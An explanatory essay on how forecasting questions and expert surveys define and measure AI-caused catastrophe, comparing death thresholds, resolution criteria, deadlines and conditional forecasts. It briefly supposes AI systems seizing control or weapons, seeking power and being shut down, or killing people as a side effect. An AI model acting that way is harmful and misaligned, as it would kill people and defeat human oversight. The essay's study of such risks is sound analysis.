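# How forecasting questions define an AI-caused catastrophe

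## What a forecasting question about AI catastrophe has to specify

A forecasting question about AI catastrophe asks for the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a very large harm, usually many deaths, before a given date. Some websites let anyone answer such questions, and research groups put them to panels of experts. The answers are percentages, but comparing them can mislead if the questions define the harm differently or use different dates.

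Forecasts of AI catastrophe can differ widely without contradicting each other, because they can define catastrophe differently. In the spring of 2026, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. In late October 2025, the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 2% chance of yes on a question from the user lbiii (2024), *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* The near-disappearance of the species could stay very unlikely even if an AI accident killed 50 people every year.

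### Where the questions come from

Metaculus users submit probabilities without placing bets. The site publishes the median, giving recent forecasts more weight, as the "community prediction". The median doesn't show how far above it the higher forecasts are. In January 2025, when 44 people had answered the 5,000 question, its Metaculus page showed a median of 1.0% and a mean of 19.1%. If all forecasts counted equally, the higher half must have averaged about 37% or more.

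Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money called mana. Traders buy shares in an outcome, and each share pays one mana if that outcome occurs. Manifold treats the price as a probability, so a Yes share priced at 0.15 mana means a 15% chance of Yes. Anyone can open a market on any topic.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs studies with two kinds of participants: experts in the subject and "superforecasters", generalists with unusually good records on shorter-range questions. Its best-known study is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known outcomes. Those were short-term questions on topics such as AI benchmarks and renewable energy. The 62% above comes from a newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys its members in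 waves.

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish AI research. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports answers from 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The group asked them about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment here means a lasting loss of control over the future, whether or not people die. This is an opinion survey, so no one will score the answers against what happens.

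### Headline and fine print

Each question on a forecasting site has resolution criteria, the written rules for which events make the answer Yes and which make it No. It also has a resolver, the person, panel or platform that applies those rules and declares the result. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve questions. They can also resolve a question as "Ambiguous", when the facts remain unclear, or "Annulled", when an assumption behind the question has failed. In both cases, nobody gets a score. Metaculus describes the criteria as "akin to a legal contract", because two careful readers who understand the question differently cannot both be scored fairly.

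People who quote a forecast mostly quote the question's headline, but the terms that define the event are in the text below it. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell question writers to make the title match the conditions, and then to "delegate the boring stuff to the fine-print". Those details can considerably change which event is being forecast.

The resolution criteria for Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives?* count each death as $10 million in losses, so 40 deaths and $600 million in damage would together meet the threshold. They also exclude ordinary software bugs, narrow systems such as speech recognition, and most swings in the stock market. A bug that crashes an airliner with 300 people aboard would therefore not count, and neither would the roughly $1 trillion that technology shares lost in January 2025, when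 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek went viral, even though both fit the question's title.

A question's resolution criteria can also change after trading begins. In February 2025, a clarification was added to the market saying that a disaster counts if a human orders it and leaves the planning to the AI, but not if the AI only helps with research. Anyone who traded before then was betting on a vaguer question. For cases in between, the creator had promised to resolve the market "N/A", which cancels it and returns the mana. As of April 2026, Manifold's rules allow only moderators and staff to do this.

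Turning a worry into a question that a resolver can check means leaving out part of the worry. For *Conditional Trees*, an FRI study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed experts about early signs of AI danger and then rewrote those signs as formal questions, so both versions are on record. One expert imagined a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of control of their own lives, does significant harm, and meets an insufficient response. The finished question drops the insufficient response and lists five concrete events, any of which is enough. One is AI systems keeping at least 1% of a country's population from all or much of their money for a year. The question writers also adjusted thresholds when an answer looked too certain to be informative, so a particular number may have been chosen only to make the question useful.

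Conversely, forecasters may answer the headline question rather than its exact definition. Under the interview script in the same study, interviewers should have an exact definition of the final outcome ready, but not everyone will ask for it, and interviewees can take the outcome "in a common sense way". Sometimes the forecasters' answers are matched to the wrong question only when the results are published. The discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, FRI's announcement of its panel, includes a correction of this kind. The report had given 23% as the probability of a "rapid" AI progress scenario by 2030, but the panelists had estimated what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario was the closest match.

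### One question taken apart

The 5,000 question also comes from *Conditional Trees*, which used it to represent "AI-related extinction by 2100". FRI had taken the definition from the XPT. The definition has four parts, and changing any of them creates a different question.

The question's threshold, the least harm that counts, is a world population below 5,000. There are a little over eight billion people, so a disaster that killed 99.9999% of them would leave about 8,000 alive, and the question would resolve No. Many other questions use a threshold of a tenth of humanity dying, which the same disaster would reach after about 800 million deaths. Because this question counts the living, it also doesn't need the counting window that death tolls require, which is the period within which deaths must fall to be added together.

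The deadline is the end of 2099. Forecasting closes on 1 January 2100, and lbiii's page schedules the resolution for 1 July, which leaves half a year to establish what happened. If AI systems seized control in 2098 but the population fell below 5,000 only in 2101, the question would resolve No. The deadline also affects the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute varied only the deadline in a LEAP question about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years, assuming rapid AI progress up to 2030. The median expert gave 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

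The question also needs a cause clause, which says how AI must be connected with the harm. McCaslin and colleagues require AI to be the "direct or proximate cause" of the deaths, meaning roughly a cause close enough to the harm to be held responsible for it. They include events that would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, "but for" the substantial involvement of AI within the year before. If an AI system designed a pathogen and people released it three years later without further help from AI, the question would resolve No on a plain reading, but probably Yes without the one-year limit. Without the cause clause, deaths from an asteroid strike would also count.

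Readers are least likely to notice who resolves a question, because the resolver can change while the wording stays the same. FRI posted this question on both Metaculus and Manifold. Administrators will decide the outcome on Metaculus, while on Manifold the market's creator decides using their own judgment, and moderators step in only in exceptional circumstances. Two people with identical views about the future could reasonably give different forecasts on the two sites if they expected the resolvers to decide a hard case differently.

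### Nested questions

Some pairs of questions do allow a strict comparison. Two questions are nested when every event that satisfies the narrower one also satisfies the broader one. If A is the narrower event and B the broader, then A implies B, and

P(A) ≤ P(B).

Imagine 100 equally likely futures. In 15 of them, a catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity. AI is the cause in 10 of those 15, and in 2 of those 10 the population falls below 5,000. The probabilities are therefore 15%, 10% and 2%. Adding a condition cannot raise the probability, because it selects only from the futures that met the earlier conditions. A question includes more futures if it sets a lower death threshold, a later deadline or a looser requirement for what counts as the cause.

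An event must be at least as likely as any narrower event it includes. The LEAP forecasts are consistent with this rule. Supposing rapid progress, the median expert gave 15% to a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and 10% to an AI-related one. Other forecasts break the rule. In early 2025, a series of thinly traded Manifold markets on AI disasters before 2029 stood at 56% for at least 10,000 deaths and 55% for at least 1,000. Those prices cannot both be right, because any disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000.

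AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives three versions of the researcher survey's extinction-or-disempowerment question. One asks about "future AI advances" causing it, one about human inability to control advanced AI causing it, and one about AI advances causing it within the next 100 years. AI Impacts relies on nesting to combine them, since a 5% chance within a century implies at least a 5% chance ever. But in 2023 the loss-of-control version had a median of 10%, while the general version, which should include that outcome, had a median of 5%. Each respondent saw only one of the three versions, so no individual was being inconsistent. The gap does show that adding a few words to name a mechanism can raise the answer, even though a narrower question should logically get an equal or lower one.

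The rule also gives false alarms when one question only appears to contain the other. The user jzima (2017) asked Metaculus whether humans will go extinct before 2100, and in November 2025 the crowd gave it a 1% chance. That is less than the 2% for AI cutting humanity below 5,000, although extinction "from anything" sounds like the broader event. Neither event contains the other, because an asteroid that killed everyone would satisfy only the extinction question, and an AI disaster with 3,000 survivors would satisfy only the other one. Taken at face value, the two forecasts still imply that in at least half of the 2%, a few thousand people or fewer survive until the end of the century. That would be odd, and rounding and a different set of forecasters seem a more likely explanation.

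### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another occurs. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* includes one on whether a global catastrophe, if it occurs, will be due to an AI failure. In June 2026, with 468 forecasters, the forecast stood at 25%. That is the chance that an AI failure would be the cause if a catastrophe occurred, not the overall chance of an AI catastrophe. The forecast could be 25% even if the chance of any global catastrophe were one in a million.

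To get the chance of an AI catastrophe one needs the other half, the probability that a catastrophe happens at all:

P(AI catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × P(AI is the cause, given a catastrophe).

The user Tamay (2018) wrote the question that supplies the condition, on whether the world population will fall by at least 10% within five years at some point before 2100. Its median forecast was 35% in November 2025. The median for the conditional question had been 27% a few weeks earlier, and multiplying the two gives about 9.5%. No forecaster entered that figure, and it should be treated as rough because the medians come from overlapping but different crowds.

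People often leave out the condition when they repeat a conditional forecast. LEAP's 10%, for example, applies only if AI progress by 2030 is rapid, and the same experts gave 2% for slow progress. The overall probability is an average of the conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely each scenario is, so it must lie within their range.

The overall probability of a catastrophe must lie between its probability if some event happens and its probability if the event doesn't, so conditional prices can be checked for consistency. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, a market with two traders, attaches various suppositions to the 5,000 question. It gave 13% if revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, doubles every two years to 2030, and 5% if it doesn't, so the overall figure can be at most 13%. It also gave 45% if developers shut down an AI for seeking power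 before 2050, and 13% if they don't, so the overall figure must be at least 13%. These prices are consistent only if the overall figure is exactly 13%, the revenue is certain to keep doubling, and the shutdown is certain not to happen.

Metaculus handles such suppositions with conditional pairs. Each pair has a "parent" question for the condition and a "child" question for the outcome, and users forecast the child twice, once for each answer to the parent. When the parent resolves, Metaculus annuls the branch that did not occur, without scoring it. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) series has four of these pairs, all with the 5,000 question as the child, so Metaculus will not score the remaining branch of each until 2100.

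## How many deaths count as a catastrophe

Questions about AI catastrophe use thresholds from 50 deaths to the loss of all but 5,000 of the world's 8.3 billion people. The forecast probability should fall as the threshold rises. How steeply it falls shows what sort of disaster forecasters have in mind, but only if the threshold is all that differs between questions. Usually there are other differences. Some questions count financial losses as well as deaths, and some let births offset deaths.

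### From a hundred deaths to a billion

One of the lowest thresholds is in a Metaculus question about whether an AI malfunction will kill at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of damage before 2032. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave this an 80% chance. A 2021 forum post, *What could small scale disasters from AI look like?*, contains an early draft of the question and a request for examples. One commenter proposed MCAS, the flight-control software behind two Boeing crashes that killed 346 people. The death toll is high enough, but it isn't clear that MCAS was AI. Accidents of this size happen every year, so a forecast with such a low threshold depends mostly on which accidents people will blame on AI.

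A companion question raises the threshold to 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, and forecasters gave it 40%, about half the probability they gave the easier question. The tenfold increase in the death threshold may not explain all of the difference, because the money threshold also rose 200-fold and only 41 people had answered the harder question, compared with 141 for the easier one.

A series of Manifold markets by the user Scrooge McDuck isolates the death toll better, because the markets differ only in the number of deaths they require. The page for *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* lists the whole series. The table below shows the prices in April 2025, and its last column is calculated from them.

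| Deaths before 2040 | Price | Implied chance of reaching the next row |
|---|---|---|
| at least 100 | 78% | 77% |
| at least 1,000 | 60% | 60% |
| at least 10,000 | 36% | 81% |
| at least 100,000 | 29% | 86% |
| at least 1 million | 25% | 72% |
| at least 10 million | 18% | 89% |
| at least 100 million | 16% | 44% |
| at least 1 billion | 7% | |

The market on a billion deaths was priced only 11 times lower than the market on a hundred, though a billion is ten million times as many. If each tenfold increase in deaths had halved the price, a billion deaths would have been priced at 0.6%. Taken literally, the prices imply that an AI disaster that killed 10 million people would very probably go on to kill 100 million. Someone could believe this because they think an AI able to kill millions would be hard to stop. Or perhaps hardly anyone had thought about the larger numbers, and the ten-million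 market had only nine traders.

Scrooge McDuck's matching series for disasters before 2029 gives some reason to suspect the second explanation. In early 2025, it stood at 56% for at least 10,000 deaths and 55% for at least 1,000. Each market has its own price, and the prices stay consistent only if traders notice a mismatch and bet against it. A trader could have bought a Yes share on 1,000 deaths for 0.55 mana and a No share on 10,000 deaths for 0.44. The pair costs 0.99 mana and pays at least 1 (2 if the death toll lands in between). But the guaranteed profit is only 0.01 mana, in play money, and the trader might wait until 2029 to collect it. Buying also moves the price, and in a market with fewer than 15 traders a small purchase can move it a lot, so the opportunity would disappear almost at once. For the same reason, one careless bet is enough to create the mismatch.

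There is a larger inconsistency between the two series. The probability of at least 10,000 deaths was 56% before 2029 but only 36% before 2040, although the extra eleven years can only make the event more likely. The two probabilities date from slightly different times in early 2025, but neglect of the questions still seems a better explanation than a sudden rise in optimism.

All these markets require the deaths to come from one source. Deaths caused by the same glitch over several months count as one disaster, but deaths from unrelated glitches are counted separately. In other questions, deaths from separate incidents are added together. One Manifold market has a threshold of 1,000 deaths by 2035. Someone asked whether a fleet of self-driving cars that was safer than human drivers but still killed people occasionally would count once the deaths added up to 1,000, and the answer was yes.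 Roughly 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year. If self-driving cars replaced every human driver and prevented 99% of those deaths, the remaining 1% would reach the threshold in about a month.

### A million deaths

At a million deaths, AI can be compared with disasters that people remember. Samotsvety (2024), a team of forecasters, used this threshold for several dangers over the following ten years. Their combined forecast was 9.7% for AI and 22% for a natural pandemic. For pandemics they had a record to start from: COVID, HIV/AIDS, the Hong Kong flu and the 1957–58 flu each killed at least a million people within the past century. Four in a hundred years gives a chance of at least one in the next ten of

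1 − (1 − 4/100)^10 ≈ 34%.

There is no such record for AI, so the 9.7% rests on judgment alone.

In February 2026, prices on Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* implied a 15% chance of this happening before 2040 and a 78% chance before 2100. The market had only eight traders, so these estimates deserve little weight.

*Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study that consulted 272 experts, also uses a threshold of more than a million deaths, but an outcome can instead count as catastrophic if it causes more than $100 billion in financial losses or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts", which the study does not quantify. The experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if current trends continue. MIT Sloan, whose researchers worked on the study with colleagues at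 the University of Queensland, presented this as far above the risk that society normally tolerates. The result does not show that experts see a 10% chance of a million deaths from each of the 18 risks, because an expert who expected AI-driven fraud to cause more than $100 billion in losses and no deaths could truthfully have given a high answer.

### How much money equals a death

If a question sets one threshold in deaths and another in money, dividing the amount of money by the number of deaths shows roughly how much money the question's author treated as equivalent to one death.

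| Question | Deaths | Damage | Damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prioritizing risks from AI* | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Metaculus, lower threshold | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Manifold, $1 billion or 100 lives | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Metaculus, higher threshold | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million |
| LEAP, spring 2026 | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

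The highest dollar value per death is 20,000 times the lowest. The question writers probably chose round numbers of deaths and dollars that each sounded serious, without meaning to value lives so differently. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage caused by AI systems* implies another value, $1 million per death, because it treats a thousand deaths and a billion dollars in damage as the same amount of harm.

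The ratio shows which half of the threshold is easier to reach. In the LEAP question, one bad accident could cause the required 50 deaths, but it would take something like a very destructive hurricane to cause $100 billion in damage. The Forecasting Research Institute found that its panelists most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. A failed power grid or hospital network could easily kill 50 people while doing far less than $100 billion in damage. So the panel's 62% is probably mostly a forecast about accidents with dozens or hundreds of deaths. In the MIT study, the financial half is much easier to reach.

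Most of these questions accept either deaths or financial damage but don't add the two together. Manifold's market on $1 billion or 100 lives does add them, counting each death as $10 million, which is not far from the figures US regulators use when they weigh the cost of safety rules. In July 2025, Manifold traders gave a 71% chance that AI would cause an incident with $1 billion in combined harm by the end of 2030.

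If harm is measured in dollars, stock market losses could count towards a catastrophe, and share values can move by far more than $1 billion in an ordinary hour. Technology shares lost a trillion dollars over DeepSeek in January 2025, which would equal 100,000 deaths at $10 million per death. The prediction market just described excludes such losses. A reader asked whether similar markets would count them, and two had no explicit exclusion. One of those two had a threshold of a million deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Its creator surely had something worse in mind than a fall in share prices, but someone applying the wording literally could have ruled that the catastrophe had already happened.

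### A tenth of humanity

Above a million deaths, question writers usually switch from numbers to shares of the population. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* requires the deaths, about 415 million, to occur within three months. In March 2025 its probability was 5%, with seven traders. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks that AI will very probably kill everyone, commented that in most cases where this happens, nobody survives. He considers it unlikely that half a billion people would die and Manifold would still be running to pay out the bets. Another user asked him what would make the death toll jump from nobody to everybody. The same question applies to the 5,000 threshold.

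The most common threshold of this kind is 10%, and it comes from research on global catastrophes in general. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, for example, defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly lead to "the loss of 10% or more of global population". "Loss" can mean deaths or a net decrease in population, and forecasting questions use both meanings. In the XPT, more than 10% of humans had to die within five years. In the Metaculus question by Tamay, the population has to decrease by at least 10% over a five-year period. These are different events because births offset some of the deaths.

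A tenth of 8.3 billion is 830 million. United Nations projections imply about 132 million births and 63 million deaths a year at present, or 660 million births and 315 million deaths over five years. Without any catastrophe, the population would grow by 345 million. For a disaster spread evenly over the five years, the number of extra deaths needed is then:

- 515 million, if 10% of people must die and ordinary deaths count (830 − 315);
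- 830 million, if 10% must die and only deaths from the catastrophe count;
- 1,175 million, if the population must fall by 10%, because the deaths must also cancel the growth (830 + 345).

The third figure is more than twice the first. Suppose an AI-designed disease killed a billion people over five years. More than 10% of humanity would have died, but births would have offset some of the deaths, so the population would be only 7.9% smaller and Tamay's question would not yet resolve Yes. If the same billion people died within a month, the population would fall by 12% and the question would resolve Yes.

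This calculation assumes that the number of births won't fall, though it might. If half as many children were born, the third figure would drop to 845 million. LEAP's wording covers only people alive at the start of the five years, so later births don't matter. But it doesn't specify whether ordinary deaths in that group count towards the 10%.

A rule about net decline can also miss a slow collapse. If the population shrinks by 2% every year, it loses

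1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%

in five years, which is just under the threshold. At 3% a year it loses 1 − 0.97^5 ≈ 14.1% and meets the threshold easily. The dividing line is a little under 2.1% a year. A steady 2% decline from the start of 2027 to the end of 2099 would leave about 1.9 billion people, so more than three quarters of humanity could disappear without Tamay's question ever resolving Yes.

The rule can also err in the other direction, by counting low birth rates as a catastrophe. If the whole world had South Korea's birth rate, its population would eventually shrink by about 3% a year, which would count as a 10% fall even if everyone lived to old age. Manifold's *Will climate change decimate humans before 2070?* deliberately counts lower fertility towards a 10% "reduction", measured against UN projections. Under that rule, a population could be "decimated" while still growing, if it ended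 up 10% smaller than the UN had projected.

### Fewer than 5,000 survivors

Metaculus' Ragnarök series also has a threshold at a 95% fall in population, which would leave about 415 million people. That is 83,000 times the 5,000 people in the XPT's threshold, but writers use "extinction" or "near-extinction" for both. In their account of the XPT's forecasts on AI, Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute list a Metaculus figure of 1.9% beside the tournament's own extinction forecasts, and say only in a footnote that the 1.9% is for a 95% fall. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) quotes a Metaculus mean of 5%, as of March 2026, for "human extinction (or almost extinction)", which could mean either threshold.

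FRI's account gives no reason for choosing 5,000. The number is close to estimates of the minimum viable population, the smallest population with a good chance of surviving in the wild. A meta-analysis of published estimates across many species found a median of 4,169. Below roughly that number, inbreeding and chance events can drive a species extinct even after the original danger has passed. If FRI based its number on this concept, 5,000 would be a sensible stand-in for extinction.

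The median fits humans only loosely, because it hides large differences between species and because an estimate for a single breeding population is a poor guide to people scattered across the globe. Fifty isolated bands of 90 people would be much less likely to survive than 4,500 people in one valley with a seed store and a doctor. *Extinction of the human species* describes the condition directly, as a catastrophe that leaves any remaining humans "unable to sustain themselves or reproduce". This is closer to what most people mean by extinction, but a resolver would have to predict the survivors' future instead of counting them. In a 2023 follow-up to the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to capture permanence by requiring the population to stay below one million for a million years, which nobody will ever be able to check.

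A threshold this low shifts the debate to whether people in remote places would survive. One XPT team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand in uncontacted tribes, and called 5,000 "an incredibly small number of people". Another team thought that even an AI bent on collecting resources would be unlikely to search every small island and jungle village for people to kill. Both arguments concern only the last 0.1% of humanity, so a forecaster could accept them and still believe that AI will probably destroy civilization.

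The arguments also assume that the AI would have to find people to kill them. Some participants imagined deaths as a side effect, for example if an AI reduced the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding. Living on a remote island would then be no protection, and a disaster that killed 10% of people would very likely kill the rest. The disagreement about the 5,000 threshold is therefore largely about whether an AI would attack people who are in its way, which would probably leave survivors, or make the planet uninhabitable, which probably wouldn't.

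### How often a catastrophe would end in extinction

In the XPT, the same groups of people forecast both thresholds, so their answers give some idea of how likely they thought the worst outcome would be once a catastrophe had begun. These are the median forecasts for 2100, made between June and October 2022, as Hadshar and FRI report them.

| Group | More than 10% of humans die within five years | Fewer than 5,000 people remain |
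|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% (30 people) | 3% (29 people) |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% (88 people) | 0.38% (88 people) |

The threshold matters about as much as the choice of group. The superforecasters' figure for catastrophe is 5.6 times their figure for extinction, and the experts' figure for catastrophe is 5.6 times the superforecasters'. Comparing the experts' 3% for extinction with the superforecasters' 2.13% for catastrophe therefore hides much of the disagreement between the groups. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), reports that four months of discussion hardly moved either side. Their record since then doesn't settle the disagreement either, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on the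 38 shorter-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

If the two events are nested, dividing the smaller probability by the larger gives the chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction:

P(fewer than 5,000 remain, given a catastrophe) = P(fewer than 5,000 remain) / P(catastrophe).

Any fall in population to 5,000 by 2100 would also meet the catastrophe threshold, provided that AI counts as the cause in both. A population that never lost a tenth of its members in any five years would still number at least about 1.7 billion in 2100. Dividing the two forecasts gives the probability that an AI catastrophe would reduce the population that far, which is 25% (3/12) for the experts and 18% (0.38/2.13) for the superforecasters. Both groups apparently thought that most AI catastrophes would leave more than 5,000 people alive. Yudkowsky's view that an AI which kills hundreds of millions will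 nearly always kill everyone implies a ratio close to 100%.

These ratios are rough, because the person with the median forecast on one question may not have the median forecast on the other. In LEAP, FRI avoided this problem when comparing AI catastrophes with catastrophes from all causes by calculating each panelist's ratio and then taking the median. The ratios also vary considerably with the choice of forecasters. The XPT scored its long-range questions partly by how well participants predicted one another's answers. Among the 16 superforecasters who did this best, the median forecasts were 1.82% for catastrophe and 0.088% for extinction, a ratio of about 5%. Among the five best experts, they were 3% and 0.24%, a ratio of 8%. Those experts gave a higher chance of catastrophe than the average superforecaster, but not of extinction.

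The comparison with nuclear war is less sensitive to such details, but which danger ranks higher depends on the threshold. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, nearly twice the figure for AI. They gave nuclear weapons a 0.074% chance of leaving fewer than 5,000 survivors, about a fifth of the figure for AI. They evidently thought that a nuclear catastrophe would almost always leave at least 5,000 survivors, while roughly one AI catastrophe in six would not.

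## Deadlines and counting windows

Besides a death toll, a question about AI catastrophe can set a deadline for the event, a counting window for the deaths, and a maximum time between AI's contribution and the event. The XPT's extinction question set that maximum at one year.

A question might use all three time limits, requiring that more than 10% of humans die within five years, that they die by the end of 2100, and that AI played a part within the year before. Such a question would resolve No for each of the following disasters, even though each kills 1.5 billion people.

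- An AI system seizes a country's weapons in November 2100, but most of the victims die in 2101. The disaster misses the deadline.
- AI-run factories leak a pollutant that kills 60 million people a year for 25 years, about as many as now die each year from all causes. No five years contain more than 300 million of these deaths, so the disaster never fits the counting window.
- In 2050 an AI system designs a type of wheat that soon replaces all others. A blight destroys it in 2054 and the victims starve within two years. AI's part in the disaster ended too early.

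LEAP and the XPT count deaths over five years, but Manifold's market on the death of more than 5% of humans counts them over only three months. A pandemic that killed a billion people evenly over two years would pass LEAP's 10% threshold but not Manifold's 5%, because it would kill only about 1.5% of humanity in any three months. Yudkowsky commented on the Manifold market that the most likely way to reach its threshold without killing everyone was a pandemic that somebody built with AI. The three-month window would exclude many such pandemics.

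A deadline can apply to the attribution to AI as well as to the deaths. Manifold's market on 1,000 deaths by 2035 resolves Yes only if an official report or a major news organisation has linked the deaths to AI by 31 December 2035. If an accident killed 1,000 people in 2034 but investigators didn't identify AI as the cause until 2037, the market would resolve No.

### Converting a forecast to another deadline

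To compare a forecast for 2100 with one for 2050, one of them has to be converted. The simplest method assumes a constant hazard, meaning that the risk is the same every year. If the hazard is h, the chance of getting through T years without the event is e^(−hT), so the probability p that it happens is

p = 1 − e^(−hT), which gives h = −ln(1 − p)/T.

Health economists use the same formula. *Cost-Utility Analysis of Venous Thromboembolism Prophylaxis Strategies*, a study on preventing blood clots after hip and knee replacements, uses it to convert the two-year risk of complications into a yearly risk.

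The hazard has to be the chance that a disaster starts, not the chance that one is under way. Samotsvety counted 12 years in the past century in which pandemics killed more than about 0.012% of the world's population, equivalent to a million people today. But those years belonged to only four outbreaks. Counting all 12 as new disasters would raise the estimated chance of a new outbreak on that scale in the next decade from 34% to 72%.

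The XPT can test the method because its participants forecast the same events for 2030, 2050 and 2100. The table converts their median forecasts for 2100, as Hadshar reports them, into forecasts for 2030 and 2050, counting from the end of 2022.

| Forecast | By 2100 | By 2050, converted | By 2050, actual forecast | By 2030, converted | By 2030, actual forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, experts | 12% | 4.5% | 5% | 1.3% | 0.35% |
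| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.77% | 0.73% | 0.22% | 0.01% |
| AI extinction, experts | 3% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.31% | 0.02% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.14% | 0.03% | 0.04% | 0.0001% |
| Nuclear catastrophe, superforecasters | 4% | 1.5% | 1.83% | 0.42% | 0.50% |

For AI catastrophe, the conversion works well for 2050 but badly for 2030, where it gives nearly four times the experts' forecast and 22 times the superforecasters'. For extinction by 2030, it gives almost 400 times the superforecasters' figure. The use of medians doesn't explain these gaps, because if every forecaster had assumed a constant hazard, the same person would have been the median forecaster for both 2030 and 2100, and the medians would have converted correctly.

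The forecasters evidently expected the risk from AI to be low at first. Many of the XPT's arguments were about whether sufficiently advanced AI would exist by the deadline, and such AI poses no risk until it exists. For nuclear weapons, which already exist, the conversion is roughly right at both dates.

Even the good match for 2050 is partly luck, because the low risk before 2030 and the high risk between 2030 and 2050 happen to cancel out. The experts' forecasts imply a yearly risk of about 0.04% until 2030, 0.24% from then until 2050, and 0.15% afterwards.

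The newer LEAP forecasts spread risk differently over time. Supposing rapid progress by 2030, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. At a constant yearly risk, that would mean 0.6% by 2030 and 3.4% by 2050, but the actual forecasts were higher, at 1% and 5%. Higher early risk would be expected, because the supposition removes most of the wait for powerful AI.

A constant hazard seems to fit smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage would happen, if it happened by 2050. The median expert gave even odds that it would happen by 2035. Combined with the 62% chance that it happens by 2050, that makes a 31% chance by 2035. Converting the 62% under a constant hazard also gives 31%. Dividing it evenly among the years would give 24%, so the formula matters when probabilities are high. Present-day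 AI could already cause an accident of this size, so there is less reason to expect a lower risk in the early years.

So I trust converting a probability between two distant deadlines more than between a distant deadline and a near one. Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, for example, gives a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within about a century. Moving the deadline from 2120 to 2100 lowers this to about 8%. That change is small compared with the difference in what counts as a catastrophe, since Ord includes any destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

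### The same price for every deadline

In early 2025, Manifold had markets on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150. All four were at 12% or 13%. If the annual risk were constant, a 12% chance by 2060 would become about 37% by 2150.

Taken literally, the prices mean that AI will either kill everyone within a few decades or almost certainly never do it. Someone could coherently believe this if they expected one dangerous period, while people are learning to control powerful AI, and very little danger after that. In a 2023 study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the experts most concerned about AI likewise thought that most of the risk over the next thousand years would come before 2100.

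But the prices are weak evidence that traders hold this view. Scrooge McDuck, in *scrooge mcduck's shortform*, points out that people who bet on extinction can't collect if they are right, and compares the prices to opinion polls. A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* makes the same point and calls such markets "mana-weighted polls".

People who think the price is too high have little reason to correct it either. A No share in the 2150 market cost about 0.87 mana and would pay 1 mana after 125 years, a return of roughly 0.1% a year. Borrowing doesn't help much, because the loans introduced in Manifold's *New financial system* (2026) cost 0.03% a day. At that rate, the interest on a No share would exceed the profit within a year and a half. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* (2024) blames this kind of locked-up money for an earlier Manifold price of 30% on AI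 wiping out humanity before 2030.

But the delay in payout can't explain why the prices are flat across deadlines. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* describes how traders discount later payouts, which moves the price furthest from the probability when they are most confident. Traders who are confident of survival should therefore pay less for a No share in the 2150 market than in the 2060 one, so the price of extinction should rise with the deadline. My guess is that many traders bet according to how worried they were about AI in general and paid little attention to the date.

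One way to avoid this is to make the date itself the answer. Manifold's market on when a rogue AI will first cause a million deaths has options for different periods and one for "Never". The probability for a deadline is the sum of the probabilities for the periods up to it, so a later deadline can't have a lower probability than an earlier one. This format forces traders to think about when the deaths would happen, though it doesn't make the forecast good.

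### Deadlines that depend on general AI

A forecast with a calendar deadline depends on both how soon powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Two people who agree about the danger will give different forecasts for 2050 if one expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do roughly whatever people can) in 2030 and the other expects it in 2080.

Some questions therefore count time from the arrival of AGI. One on Metaculus is *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024). In October 2025 forecasters gave this a 2% chance, down from 7% early that year. The 5,000 question by lbiii, which has a fixed deadline of 2100, also stood at 2%. If AGI arrives soon, the two forecasts together imply little risk between the end of the five-year window and 2100, but they come from different crowds and Metaculus displays them as whole percentages.

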